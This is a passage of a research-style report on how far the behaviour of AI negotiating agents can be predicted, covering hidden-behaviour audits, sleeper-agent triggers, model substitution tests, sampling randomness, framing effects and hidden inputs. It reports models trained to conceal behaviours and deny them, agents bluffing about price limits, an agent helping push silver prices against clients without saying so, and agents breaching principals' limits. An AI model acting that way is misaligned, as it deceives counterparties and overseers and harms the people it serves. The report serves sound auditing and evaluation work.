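Most hidden training is probably much cruder than that, and auditors can find some of it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

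With ordinary chat access, including control of the system prompt, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had the model continue raw text outside the chat format from many different openings written by a helper model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than this one. Success also depended on how the behavior was trained. The investigator did worst on models trained first on example conversations and then with a method that penalized confessions, averaging 22.2% across tools.

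One of the hidden behaviors was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The same method might expose a seller's agent that went easy on one customer, but only an auditor who could run the model in this unusual way could use it, not a buyer in the middle of a negotiation.

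Hidden behavior is harder to detect when it appears only under narrower conditions. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model almost never detected its hidden loyalty unless they already knew whom it favored. Access to the model's internals may help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, on a public copy of a sleeper agent, found phrases close to the trigger without ever activating the hidden behavior.

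In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors using only questions succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the hidden bias (correlation 0.79). But negotiating agents usually keep their written reasoning private. Liu and colleagues' scaffold, for example, deleted it before passing each message to the other side.

These success rates may be out of date, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a stronger investigator would probably succeed more often. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

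### When someone replaces the model

An audit covers only the model the auditor examined. The seller can switch to another model the next day without changing the prompt. The company that hosts the model can also change it, perhaps by updating it under the same product name or by serving a compressed copy that costs less to run. The seller may be as unaware of this change as the buyer.

A statistical test can detect many such changes. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service in question, then measures how much the two sets of replies differ. Some difference will arise by chance. To find out how much, the tester pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups, measures the difference again and repeats this thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

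The number of replies needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the tester offers $55 and records only whether the agent accepts. About 40 runs of each agent would usually be enough to distinguish a 1% acceptance rate from a 20% rate, but telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each. Comparing the full text of the replies can reveal a change in fewer runs because text carries more information than a yes or no, but the comparison may pick up a difference in phrasing that has no effect on the floor.

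The test needs a trusted copy of the model running with the same prompt, scaffold and decoding settings, since a difference in temperature alone could make the test report a mismatch. Passing shows only that the two sources behaved alike on those prompts at that time. The test would miss behavior that depends on a rare trigger, and a seller who recognized the tester could serve the approved model to the tester and another one to customers. Repeating the test at random times from ordinary customer accounts would make that substitution harder, but a one-time buyer is unlikely to do this.

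### What the model's name is worth

If the seller disclosed the model's name along with the prompt, it would help the buyer a great deal, provided the model is public and nobody has modified it. The buyer could then run the same model with the same prompt, offer it $55 several hundred times and count the acceptances.

Liu and colleagues' results indicate how much can be learned from such a count. They gave their buyer's prompt to many models, with four runs on each of the 128 test products. The last row shows their trained buyer for comparison.

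| Model | Share of possible savings, in completed deals | Runs with an offer over budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 42.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 5.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct-2507, as released | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct-2507, after training | 83.9% | 0.1% |

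A counterparty that knew only the prompt would have had to allow for a breach rate anywhere from zero to one run in four. Learning that the model was GPT-5.4 would have narrowed that range to less than 1%. No breaches in 512 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but that is low enough to rely on for most purchases.

The model's name has to be exact, however. "Qwen3-30B" covers four rows of the table, and their breach rates range from 0.1% to 25.4% depending on the version, whether the model reasons before it answers, and the extra training. The rates also depend on the opponent. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, Qwen3-30B-Instruct-2507 without the extra training went over budget in 32.4% of runs instead of 10.4%. A buyer who wants a useful estimate has to test the agent against tactics like its own.

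For other traits, the model's name matters less because the leading models are alike. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran five unmodified models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on their prompt. All five misled the other side about their limits, with average honesty ratings between 1.11 and 1.36 out of 4. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its limit was $1.32. Here the disclosed prompt is more useful than the model's name, because a buyer who has read the $60 floor will recognize "I can't go below $75" as a bluff whichever model wrote it.

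## Random sampling: the same agent can answer differently

Suppose the buyer knows the seller's exact model and prompt, and offers $55 in the same words in two fresh conversations. The agent may refuse the first time and accept the second, even though the seller changed nothing, because the software draws each token at random.

### How scores become a choice

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

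P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + …]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum in the brackets covers every token, so the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between scores matter, and a low temperature magnifies them.

Suppose the agent's answer to the $55 offer depends on a single token, "reject" or "accept", and every other token scores too low to matter. If "reject" scores 2 higher, the chance of acceptance is 1 / (1 + exp(2 / T)). The table gives the result for this gap and two others.

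| Temperature | "Reject" scores 2 higher | "Reject" scores 0.1 higher | "Accept" scores 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 45% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2 in a billion | 27% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Lowering the temperature makes the agent more consistent, but makes it more likely to obey the system prompt only if the obedient answer already scores higher. If the prompt forbids accepting an offer but fine-tuning or a note in the stock record has given "accept" the highest score, the agent will accept every time at temperature 0.

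The middle column shows that when two answers are nearly tied, the choice between them is still quite random even at a low temperature. How often answers are nearly tied depends on the model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested three open-weight models in a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. The models answered without reasoning first. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to the highest setting in the analysis, the share of replies that went against a model's usual choice for that prompt rose from 9.3% to 31.4% for Qwen3.8, but only from 1.5% to 6.9% for Gemma 4. A buyer who knew the temperature but not the model would therefore not know how random the agent was.

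Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, and drops the rest. In the first column, it would keep "accept" at temperature 1 but drop it at temperature 0.5, where "reject" alone already has 98%. A seller can therefore eliminate a small chance of a breach with a setting that does not appear in the prompt.

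### How one early token redirects a reply

Most replies depend on more than one token. The software adds each token it draws to the context for the next one, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

Suppose the seller's agent opens with "Thanks, but" in 90% of runs and "Let me see" in the other 10%. It accepts $55 in 1% of runs after the first opening and in 60% after the second. The probability of a breach is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 6.9%, and nearly nine in ten breaches begin with "Let me see". That opening does not commit the agent to a concession, but it makes one a much more natural continuation.

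A model that reasons in writing may sample thousands of tokens before it answers. If it happens to start with the cost of unsold stock, the rest of its reasoning may almost always lead to a sale. By then, the token "accept" may have a probability close to 100%, although few runs would have reasoned that way. Reasoning can also make runs more alike, because a model that starts badly may still notice the $60 rule before it replies. In experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the original Qwen3-30B went over budget about four times as often without reasoning as with it.

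Agents that take several actions in a row can diverge in the same way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs in which four models each worked on 200 questions ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and Llama 3.1 70B was the least, averaging 4.2. Different sequences can still lead to the same answer, so these figures probably overstate how much the outcomes varied. Consistent answers were not always correct, since the agents sometimes gave the same wrong answer in run after run.

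### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

Even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, a shared server often gives different replies to the same context because of differences in the arithmetic.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from many long sums, so the order of addition can change them too.

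A server processes requests from many customers in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, to use the hardware efficiently. The last digits of the agent's scores therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the agent then continues from a different token.

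Even with random sampling turned off, a model can answer the same prompt differently depending on which other requests are processed in the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab found that an identical batch gives exactly the same result every time in ordinary use, which rules out a common earlier explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Customers can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so the variation is effectively random to them.

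One lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

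At token 103, the outputs split between two correct descriptions of the same place, which suggests that much of this variation is only in wording. An agent that clearly favors refusing $55 will probably refuse it on a busy server too. The decision is more likely to change when it is close, or when a small change in wording alters the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

### What repeatability costs

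In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the lab's fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimization. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, open-source software for running models, compared with 61.5% for the lab's version. vLLM, a similar program, has an optional setting, still in beta, that is documented in *Batch Invariance*. With it, even a run at temperature 0.7 repeats exactly if the user fixes the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws.

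The penalty can be larger on busy servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could slow the other requests in its batch, cutting the server's total output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers mostly use such methods for debugging and verification rather than for ordinary customers.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast standard kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt by itself, then adds dummy entries to the batch to keep its size constant while the model writes. In one comparison, a step of writing took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with the slower repeatable ones and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees repeatable output only if the model, settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors all stay the same.

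A seller who rents a leading commercial model may be unable to set the temperature to 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, as GPT-6 Astra always does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. Many sellers therefore couldn't keep a promise to run the agent "at temperature 0", and keeping it would not ensure identical replies.

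### How much a single negotiation varies

Repeating the same negotiation can isolate the effect of chance, which wasn't possible in the MIT competition. Two studies did something like this, and their results seem to conflict on how much chance matters.

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) ran 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, at a temperature of only 0.1. The opponent defected at random, with a probability that varied between games. With the same prompt, and against an opponent that never defected, the model still defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others. Chojnacki concludes that even a small temperature can drastically change an agent's strategy.

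That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because this part of the study used only one temperature and one old model, and the games differed in length. But a large spread is plausible in a repeated game, since the agent's own moves enter the context for later rounds. An agent that happens to defect in round one may keep defecting because it has done so before.

The other study, *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), found that models' average scores varied very little between runs. Agents bargained over goods, taxi rides, meals and flats in 160 tasks, with the same model playing both buyers and sellers. A score of up to 100 rewarded deals that were quick, valuable and evenly split. When the researchers repeated all 160 tasks with three random seeds, the standard deviation of each model's average was between 0.9 and 2.0 points, while the best and worst models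 were 19 points apart. On a subset of 32 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 42.4 at temperature 0, 42.6 at 0.7 and 41.9 at 1.

Single negotiations can vary much more than these averages do. If chance affects each task independently, averaging over 160 tasks divides the standard deviation by the square root of 160, or about 12.6. A standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.0 points in the average therefore implies one of roughly 11 to 25 points in a typical single task. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three seeds, and it includes randomness from the agents on both sides. A swing of that size is comparable to the whole gap between the best and worst models.

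An average can also hide the one event the buyer of the $60 item cares about. Suppose the agent sells at $65 in 95% of runs and breaches its floor by selling at $55 in the other 5%. Its average price is $64.50, and doubling the breach probability to 10% would lower that average by only 50 cents.

Some behavior hardly varies. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents shared a resource that ran out if they took too much. When all had equal power, groups of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini agents preserved it in every run at every temperature, and their total payoff changed by less than about 5%. When one agent had the power of a king, the GPT-4o-mini groups exhausted it in every run. Each condition had only five runs, so the experiment could have missed rarer outcomes. But when a model strongly favors one course, random sampling rarely changes its choice, and a prompt that produces such a preference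 can make even a single negotiation predictable. Weaker instructions may not make it predictable, and Oesterheld and colleagues got mixed responses to identical threats in their surrogate-goal experiments.

A principal can also have ordinary program code make the decision instead of the model. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents run an online business, needed suppliers that treated every agent alike. If a language model had set the suppliers' prices, sampling would have changed them from run to run. Code with a fixed seed sets them instead, and a model only writes the chat messages that convey each decision. The code rejects any acceptance at a price more than half a cent away from its own quote. A seller could enforce the $60 floor in the same way, but the buyer wouldn't learn about that code from the system prompt.

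### What a buyer learns from running a copy

A buyer who can reproduce the seller's agent can usually estimate the probability of a breach only by running the agent many times and counting the breaches. Some services report the probability of each token, but OpenAI doesn't offer this when its models reason before answering. Even where token probabilities are available, the probability of the final "accept" applies only to the reasoning the agent produced in that run.

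If the copy accepts $55 in 120 of 1,000 runs, the breach probability in that context is about 12%, give or take two points. Another 10,000 runs would make the estimate more precise, but the buyer still couldn't tell whether the real agent will accept $55 in its next reply.

The exception would be a seller who ran the agent on a repeatable server and disclosed the seed along with everything else. A buyer with identical hardware and software could then compute the exact reply in advance, provided the agent read nothing the buyer couldn't see. Few sellers would want this, because the buyer could privately test messages on a copy of the agent until one worked, then send that message to the real agent. This would be even worse for the seller than repeated attempts in the open.

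Sometimes the copy never breaches. If it breaches with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a breach, the buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the breach probability is below 1%, meaning that an agent with a higher probability would go 300 trials without a breach less than 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the probability is below 0.1%, the buyer would need about 3,000 trials without a breach.

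The trials have to be independent, so the buyer should start each one in a new conversation, with a new seed and no memory of earlier trials. With a fixed seed on a repeatable server, 300 runs would produce 300 copies of one reply and count as a single trial. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same results, so any variation must come from the model. A buyer who wants to measure the model's own randomness should likewise hold the stock record and search results fixed.

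The limit also applies only to the contexts the buyer has tried. In the experiments of Liu, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a clean record across many products, but with only four runs each. For any one product, four clean runs are compatible with a breach probability as high as 53%. And 300 refusals of a plain $55 offer in the first message put no limit on how often the agent would accept $55 after nine rounds of haggling.

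## How the conversation changes what the agent does

After nine rounds of haggling, the seller's agent is working from a much longer text than when the first offer arrived, and the buyer wrote about half of the additions. An extreme opening price, an appeal to a shared loss or simple persistence can change what the agent does, even if the buyer's messages contain no disguised instructions and the system prompt stays the same.

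### A shrinking share of the text

Every message adds to the context, so the system prompt becomes a smaller share of it. If the prompt is 400 tokens long and each message adds 100, the prompt makes up half of the context after four messages and a tenth after 36.

A calculation called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. These contributions are weighted, and the weights add up to one, so new messages can reduce the weight on the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly for this reason. But a passage's influence depends on its position as well as its length. *SeDT* (2026) describes a well-documented tendency for models to attend most to the beginning and end of a long text and to neglect the middle. That favors the system prompt,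 which comes first, over a condition the two sides agreed on halfway through the conversation.

An agent that has drifted may still be able to recite its instructions. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models rules about matters such as numbers, format and role, then tested them at five points in long conversations. Compliance ranged from 62.4% to 100% depending on the model, so drift is not inevitable, at least in conversations like these. In 88.6% of the failures, the model still remembered the rule it had stopped applying. A buyer who asks the seller's agent for its floor and hears "$60" therefore learns little about whether the agent will hold to it.

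### One request in five wordings

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from a simulated silver market. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, put Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight Google model, in the role of a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. The scenario came from an antitrust complaint that quoted chats between bank traders who coordinated their trades to move the price. The agent's job was "to serve clients, manage risk, and maximize profit." In each simulated assignment, another bank, UBS, sent it 58 messages, and the agent faced six requests to help push the price. Pushing the price could trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which buy or sell automatically when the price reaches a set level, and cost those clients money.

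The agent's instructions and the market stayed the same while the wording of UBS's messages varied. Each of the five versions ran ten times, for 60 requests per version. Margolin counted the agent as going along if it traded in the direction UBS wanted. The middle column shows how the first request differed.

| Wording | Added to "Can you help me push silver down?" | Agent went along |
|---|---|---|
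| Neutral | Nothing | 5% |
| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 10% |
| Credit | As for gain, plus a remark that the agent's weight makes it happen | 18% |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 25% |
| Blame | As for loss, plus a remark that the agent is the one who must change it | 33% |

The increases over neutral wording were statistically significant for credit, loss and blame, but not for gain. UBS's warning could work even when it was false. At the first request in one of the blame runs, the agent's market update showed that it held no silver position, so a high price was not costing it anything.

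When the wording invoked loss or blame, agents complied 35 times, 31 of them at the first two requests. Every run presented the requests in the same order, so it is unclear whether the wording's effect wore off or the later requests were easier to refuse.

The agent's replies did not reliably predict its trades. On days with chat but no trading, it agreed in 20% of its replies to UBS's proposals under neutral wording, 80% under loss wording and 69% under blame wording. When it could trade, it agreed to 18 requests under loss wording without making the trade. Under blame wording, it made the requested trade 20 times but never said in its direct reply that it would.

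When a second bank endorsed each request, the rate under credit wording rose from 18% to 40%, but the other rates did not change significantly. Memos from the agent's own management reporting a recent loss or profit made it trade 10 to 19 times as much before UBS had said anything, but did not make it significantly more likely to help UBS.

### The weight of what came before

Margolin then tested whether the latest request or the earlier conversation mattered more. He returned to saved decisions, swapped in a different request or a different history, and measured the probability that the agent's next order would favor UBS. The probability was 18% with neutral wording throughout. Framing only the latest request raised it to an average of 27%, framing only the earlier conversation raised it to 41%, and framing both raised it to 44%. The earlier conversation alone produced about 22 of the 26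 points of increase. These are the model's probabilities under slightly different conditions, not counts of trades, so the differences between them are more informative than the levels.

The conversation history includes the agent's own replies. In another set of saved decisions, Margolin replaced all of these with scripted messages agreeing with UBS and left the trades unchanged. The probability of going along rose by 14.6 percentage points. Replacing only the refusals with real replies from runs in which the agent had gone along raised it by 3.5 points. An accommodating reply meant to be polite may therefore make the agent more likely to concede later. However, adding the real Deutsche Bank trader's old messages to the history, as if the agent had written them, made the agent agree more often in words but had no clear effect on its trades.

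A second model, Ministral 3 14B, also showed how early choices can persist. In five runs with neutral wording that differed only in their random seed, it went along with none of the requests in three runs, and with 83% and 50% in the other two. Changing the wording had no significant effect on this model, though there were only five runs of each wording. It went along with 27% of requests under neutral wording and between 13% and 33% under the others.

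The evidence for the framing effect therefore comes from one small model, ten runs per wording and a manuscript that Margolin still described as in progress in November 2026. With so few runs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points between individual wordings, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The agent's instructions were also broad. "Serve clients" and "maximize profit" can conflict, and UBS's wording may have influenced which one the agent favored. A price limit leaves less room for that kind of influence.

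### Opening prices

A number can influence an agent without any emotional appeal. In anchoring, an effect first studied in people, the first figure mentioned pulls later judgments toward it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told selling agents to open above their target price. Final prices rose with all four of the 2024 models they tested as both buyer and seller. In one negotiation over an apartment, raising the opening price from $2,550 to $2,750 increased the final price from $2,150 to $2,450.

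Warning the buyer about the tactic undid only about a sixth to a half of the average increase, depending on the model. But QwQ, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, lost nothing on average to the high opening once it was warned.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices still closely followed the opening offer in newer models, the leading ones at the time. Liang and Xu found that the final payment was strongly related to the opening offer when the buyer went first, and much less so when the seller did. Both results are correlations, and an agent that opens aggressively may also bargain harder later, so anchoring may not explain all of the relationship.

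Anchoring can cost the seller money even if its agent never breaks the disclosed rule. A buyer who knows the floor is $60 can open at $61, and the agent may not be able to bring the price back up to $80 easily.

### Price limits over many rounds

Agents usually keep to a clear numerical limit, but how often they break it can depend heavily on the opponent. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds among five models from 2025. The prompts gave each agent a hard price limit and told it to check any deal against that limit. When some price satisfied both sides' limits, each model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations.

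In the other 5,000 negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's minimum price, as when a buyer with $55 wants the $60 item, so the right outcome was no deal. OpenAI's o3 never sold below its minimum in these cases. DeepSeek-V3 did in 0.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9% and GPT-4.1 in 2.3%.

When o3 was the buyer, however, the rate was 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% for GPT-4.1. Each seller faced the five buyer models equally often, so these figures imply that all of those two sellers' breaches happened against o3, and none in the 800 negotiations each had with the other four buyers. Someone who tested GPT-4.1 with any of those four would have concluded that it kept to its floor. o3 conceded more slowly than any other buyer.

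Zhu, Sun and colleagues (*The Automated but Risky Game*, 2025) let models bargain over cars, electronics and property in free conversation for up to 30 rounds. They tested nine models and gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost.

| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
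| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Most sellers broke their limits more often when the buyer's budget was below cost. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B reached almost 18.5%, and o4-mini broke its limits as a seller only under these conditions.

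As a buyer, o3 went over budget in 2.73% of cases in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but in only 0.1% of the negotiations where Bergemann and colleagues had made a deal impossible. Bergemann and colleagues' stricter prompt may explain some of the difference, and so may the way each team identified agreements. Their agents had to make and accept offers through formal commands, whereas Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge from the conversation whether the two sides had agreed and at what price. Both sets of rates cover whole negotiations, so they don't show whether a breach becomes more likely with each round.

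Agents can also bargain badly without breaking a limit. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker buyer agents with low budgets often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. Stating a firm minimum therefore may not stop the other side's agent from asking for less.

Buyers with generous budgets, by contrast, tended to accept the first price within their budget, although their instructions told them to get the lowest price they could. The average discount off the retail price differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Some agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked, despite an instruction not to unless necessary. The seller then named a price near that figure, and the buyer paid more than the item's listed price. A limit in the instructions can thus affect how hard an agent bargains, as well as which deals it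 may accept.

### Where wording makes less difference

Some models are much less sensitive to wording than others. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models one-off dilemmas, such as whether a country should limit its autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. When they added numerical payoffs to the same stories, the share of choices that were best for both sides combined fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. The share hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

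GPT-4o barely reacted but its successors did, so a newer model was not necessarily more consistent. A model that ignores one change of wording may still react to another. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice 91% of the time on average.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found stable behavior over a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model decided how much to pay into a common fund that benefited everyone. Llama 3.3 70B agents sustained high contributions, while most o1-mini agents ended up contributing nothing. Rewriting the prompt as a story left these patterns largely unchanged. The researchers tested the story version on only those two models, both from 2024.

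Neither result directly contradicts Margolin's. In both experiments, the researchers varied how they described the situation, and no opponent argued for a particular choice over many messages. Since the earlier conversation had much more effect on Gemma than the latest request, a test without such a conversation could miss most of the effect. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that every agent is as easy to sway as Gemma.

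### Putting a number on sensitivity to wording

A buyer or an auditor can measure this sensitivity by presenting the same choice in different words. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a score for doing so. The tester describes the same game in several ways without changing the payoffs, runs each version many times, and records how often the model takes each action. For two wordings that give action probabilities p and q, the score is:

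R = 1 − D(p, q) / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they have no action in common, so R runs from 0 to 1. With more than two wordings, the score uses the pair that differs most.

They illustrate the method with older models, using cooperation rates they read off another study's charts. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a business meeting and cooperated in about 99% of runs when it was a conversation between friends, which gives a score of about 0.05. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 9% and 32% of runs in the same two stories, respectively, which gives about 0.94. A model that ignored the game completely would score 1, so a high score does not mean that a model plays well.

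The score can also be reassuringly high when the buyer's chance of getting a breach has changed a great deal. An agent that accepts $55 in 1% of runs after a plain offer and in 20% after an appeal to shared losses scores about 0.92. Margolin's agent would score about 0.90 for the change from neutral wording to blame, even though it complied more than six times as often after blame. For a floor price, the highest breach probability across the wordings tested is more useful than a score that summarizes how much the agent's behavior differs between them.

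### The buyer helps produce the behavior it is predicting

The buyer sees the whole conversation, but it doesn't exist before the negotiation starts, and the buyer will write half of it. Even if the agent's policy is completely fixed, the breach probability depends on what the buyer says, so there is no single probability that the agent will accept $55.

Suppose the probability is 1% after a plain offer and 12% after eight rounds of complaints about a tight budget. The 1% figure is enough for a buyer who intends to ask once, but a buyer who will try anything needs to know the highest probability that any sequence of messages could produce. The seller needs to know that maximum too, because it can't choose which kind of buyer it gets. Testing can show that some approach reaches 12%, but it can't easily rule out an untried one that works better.

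A buyer that uses its own agent doesn't fully control even its half of the conversation. That agent's messages depend on random sampling and on the replies it gets from the seller's agent. To predict the seller's reply in round six, the buyer would first have to predict its own agent's messages in the first five rounds.

Buyers' beliefs about the floor can also affect how well it holds. A buyer who trusts the disclosed $60 limit will stop after the first refusal, so the agent never faces the prolonged pressure that might make it give way. A buyer who doubts the limit will keep pushing and may sometimes succeed, which encourages others to try. The same agent with the same prompt could therefore have a nearly perfect record with trusting buyers and a poor one with skeptical buyers. This matters much less for a seller like o3 in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, which kept to its limit in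 all 1,000 negotiations where no acceptable deal existed, whichever model was buying.

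## Inputs the other side does not see, and messages written to steer the agent

The buyer can read every message in the conversation, but the seller's agent may also read stock records, saved notes and web pages. The seller supplies much of this text and may have good reasons to keep it private. Some of it comes from outsiders, who can write it to take control of the agent.

### An instruction with a hidden argument

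Suppose the seller replaces "do not sell below $60" with "follow current pricing guidance" and shows the buyer the new prompt. On Monday the guidance file sets a floor of $60. On Tuesday a manager changes the floor to $45, and the agent starts accepting $50, although the prompt the buyer saw has not changed.

The agent's price floor depends on both the prompt and the guidance, and the buyer sees only the prompt. An agent that accepts $50 on Tuesday has followed its instructions, so its breach probability is zero. If the prompt had contained the $60 floor and a hidden note had overridden it, the same sale would have been a breach. A low breach probability is therefore of little use to a buyer when the instruction forbids nothing definite.

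One way to judge an instruction is to assume the agent obeys it and list the floors it allows across all possible values of the hidden input.

| Disclosed instruction | What the buyer cannot see | Possible floors |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not sell below $60" | Nothing the rule depends on | $60 |
| "Do not sell below twice our cost" | The cost, which the buyer puts at $25 to $35 | $50 to $70 |
| "Follow current pricing guidance, but never sell below $60" | The guidance file | $60 or more |
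| "Follow current pricing guidance" | The guidance file | Any price |

A buyer can still rely on the third instruction, because the disclosed number limits the file's effect. The fourth discloses the source of the floor but not its value.

### How hidden text reaches the agent

A firm's price lists and policies are often too long to include in full, so the scaffold searches them and adds the passages that best match the current conversation. The buyer's words can therefore affect what the agent reads. If the buyer mentions a repeat order, the search may return a page about discounts for regular customers that the agent would not otherwise have seen. If the search misses the latest guidance, the agent may apply last month's price floor, and then even the seller would predict its reply wrongly.

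An agent's saved memory may contain notes from earlier negotiations. A note that a buyer eventually paid $80 last time gives the agent a reason to hold out, so two buyers who have read the same prompt may get quite different treatment. Models often write these notes themselves, so a mistake in one negotiation can affect the next.

Tool results can change from minute to minute. An agent that checks a competitor's price before each reply may refuse $62 at ten o'clock and accept it five minutes later because the competitor has cut its price. If the lookup fails, the agent has to answer without the figure or guess it.

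The principal can also send new orders during the negotiation. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, included such changes in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test in which 17 models bargained for a principal with a limit. In 30% of the situations, the simulated principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. A counterparty that had read only the original instructions would have thought those deals were allowed, although the principal had already forbidden them. So a hidden update can change which deals are allowed without reliably changing what the agent does.

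Liu's agents also had a private channel for asking the principal's permission. They could accept good offers on their own, but had to ask about offers closer to the limit. The simulated principal approved anything that met the limit. A real principal might answer the same request differently at different times, and the counterparty would see only the agent's answer.

### Private facts and secret orders

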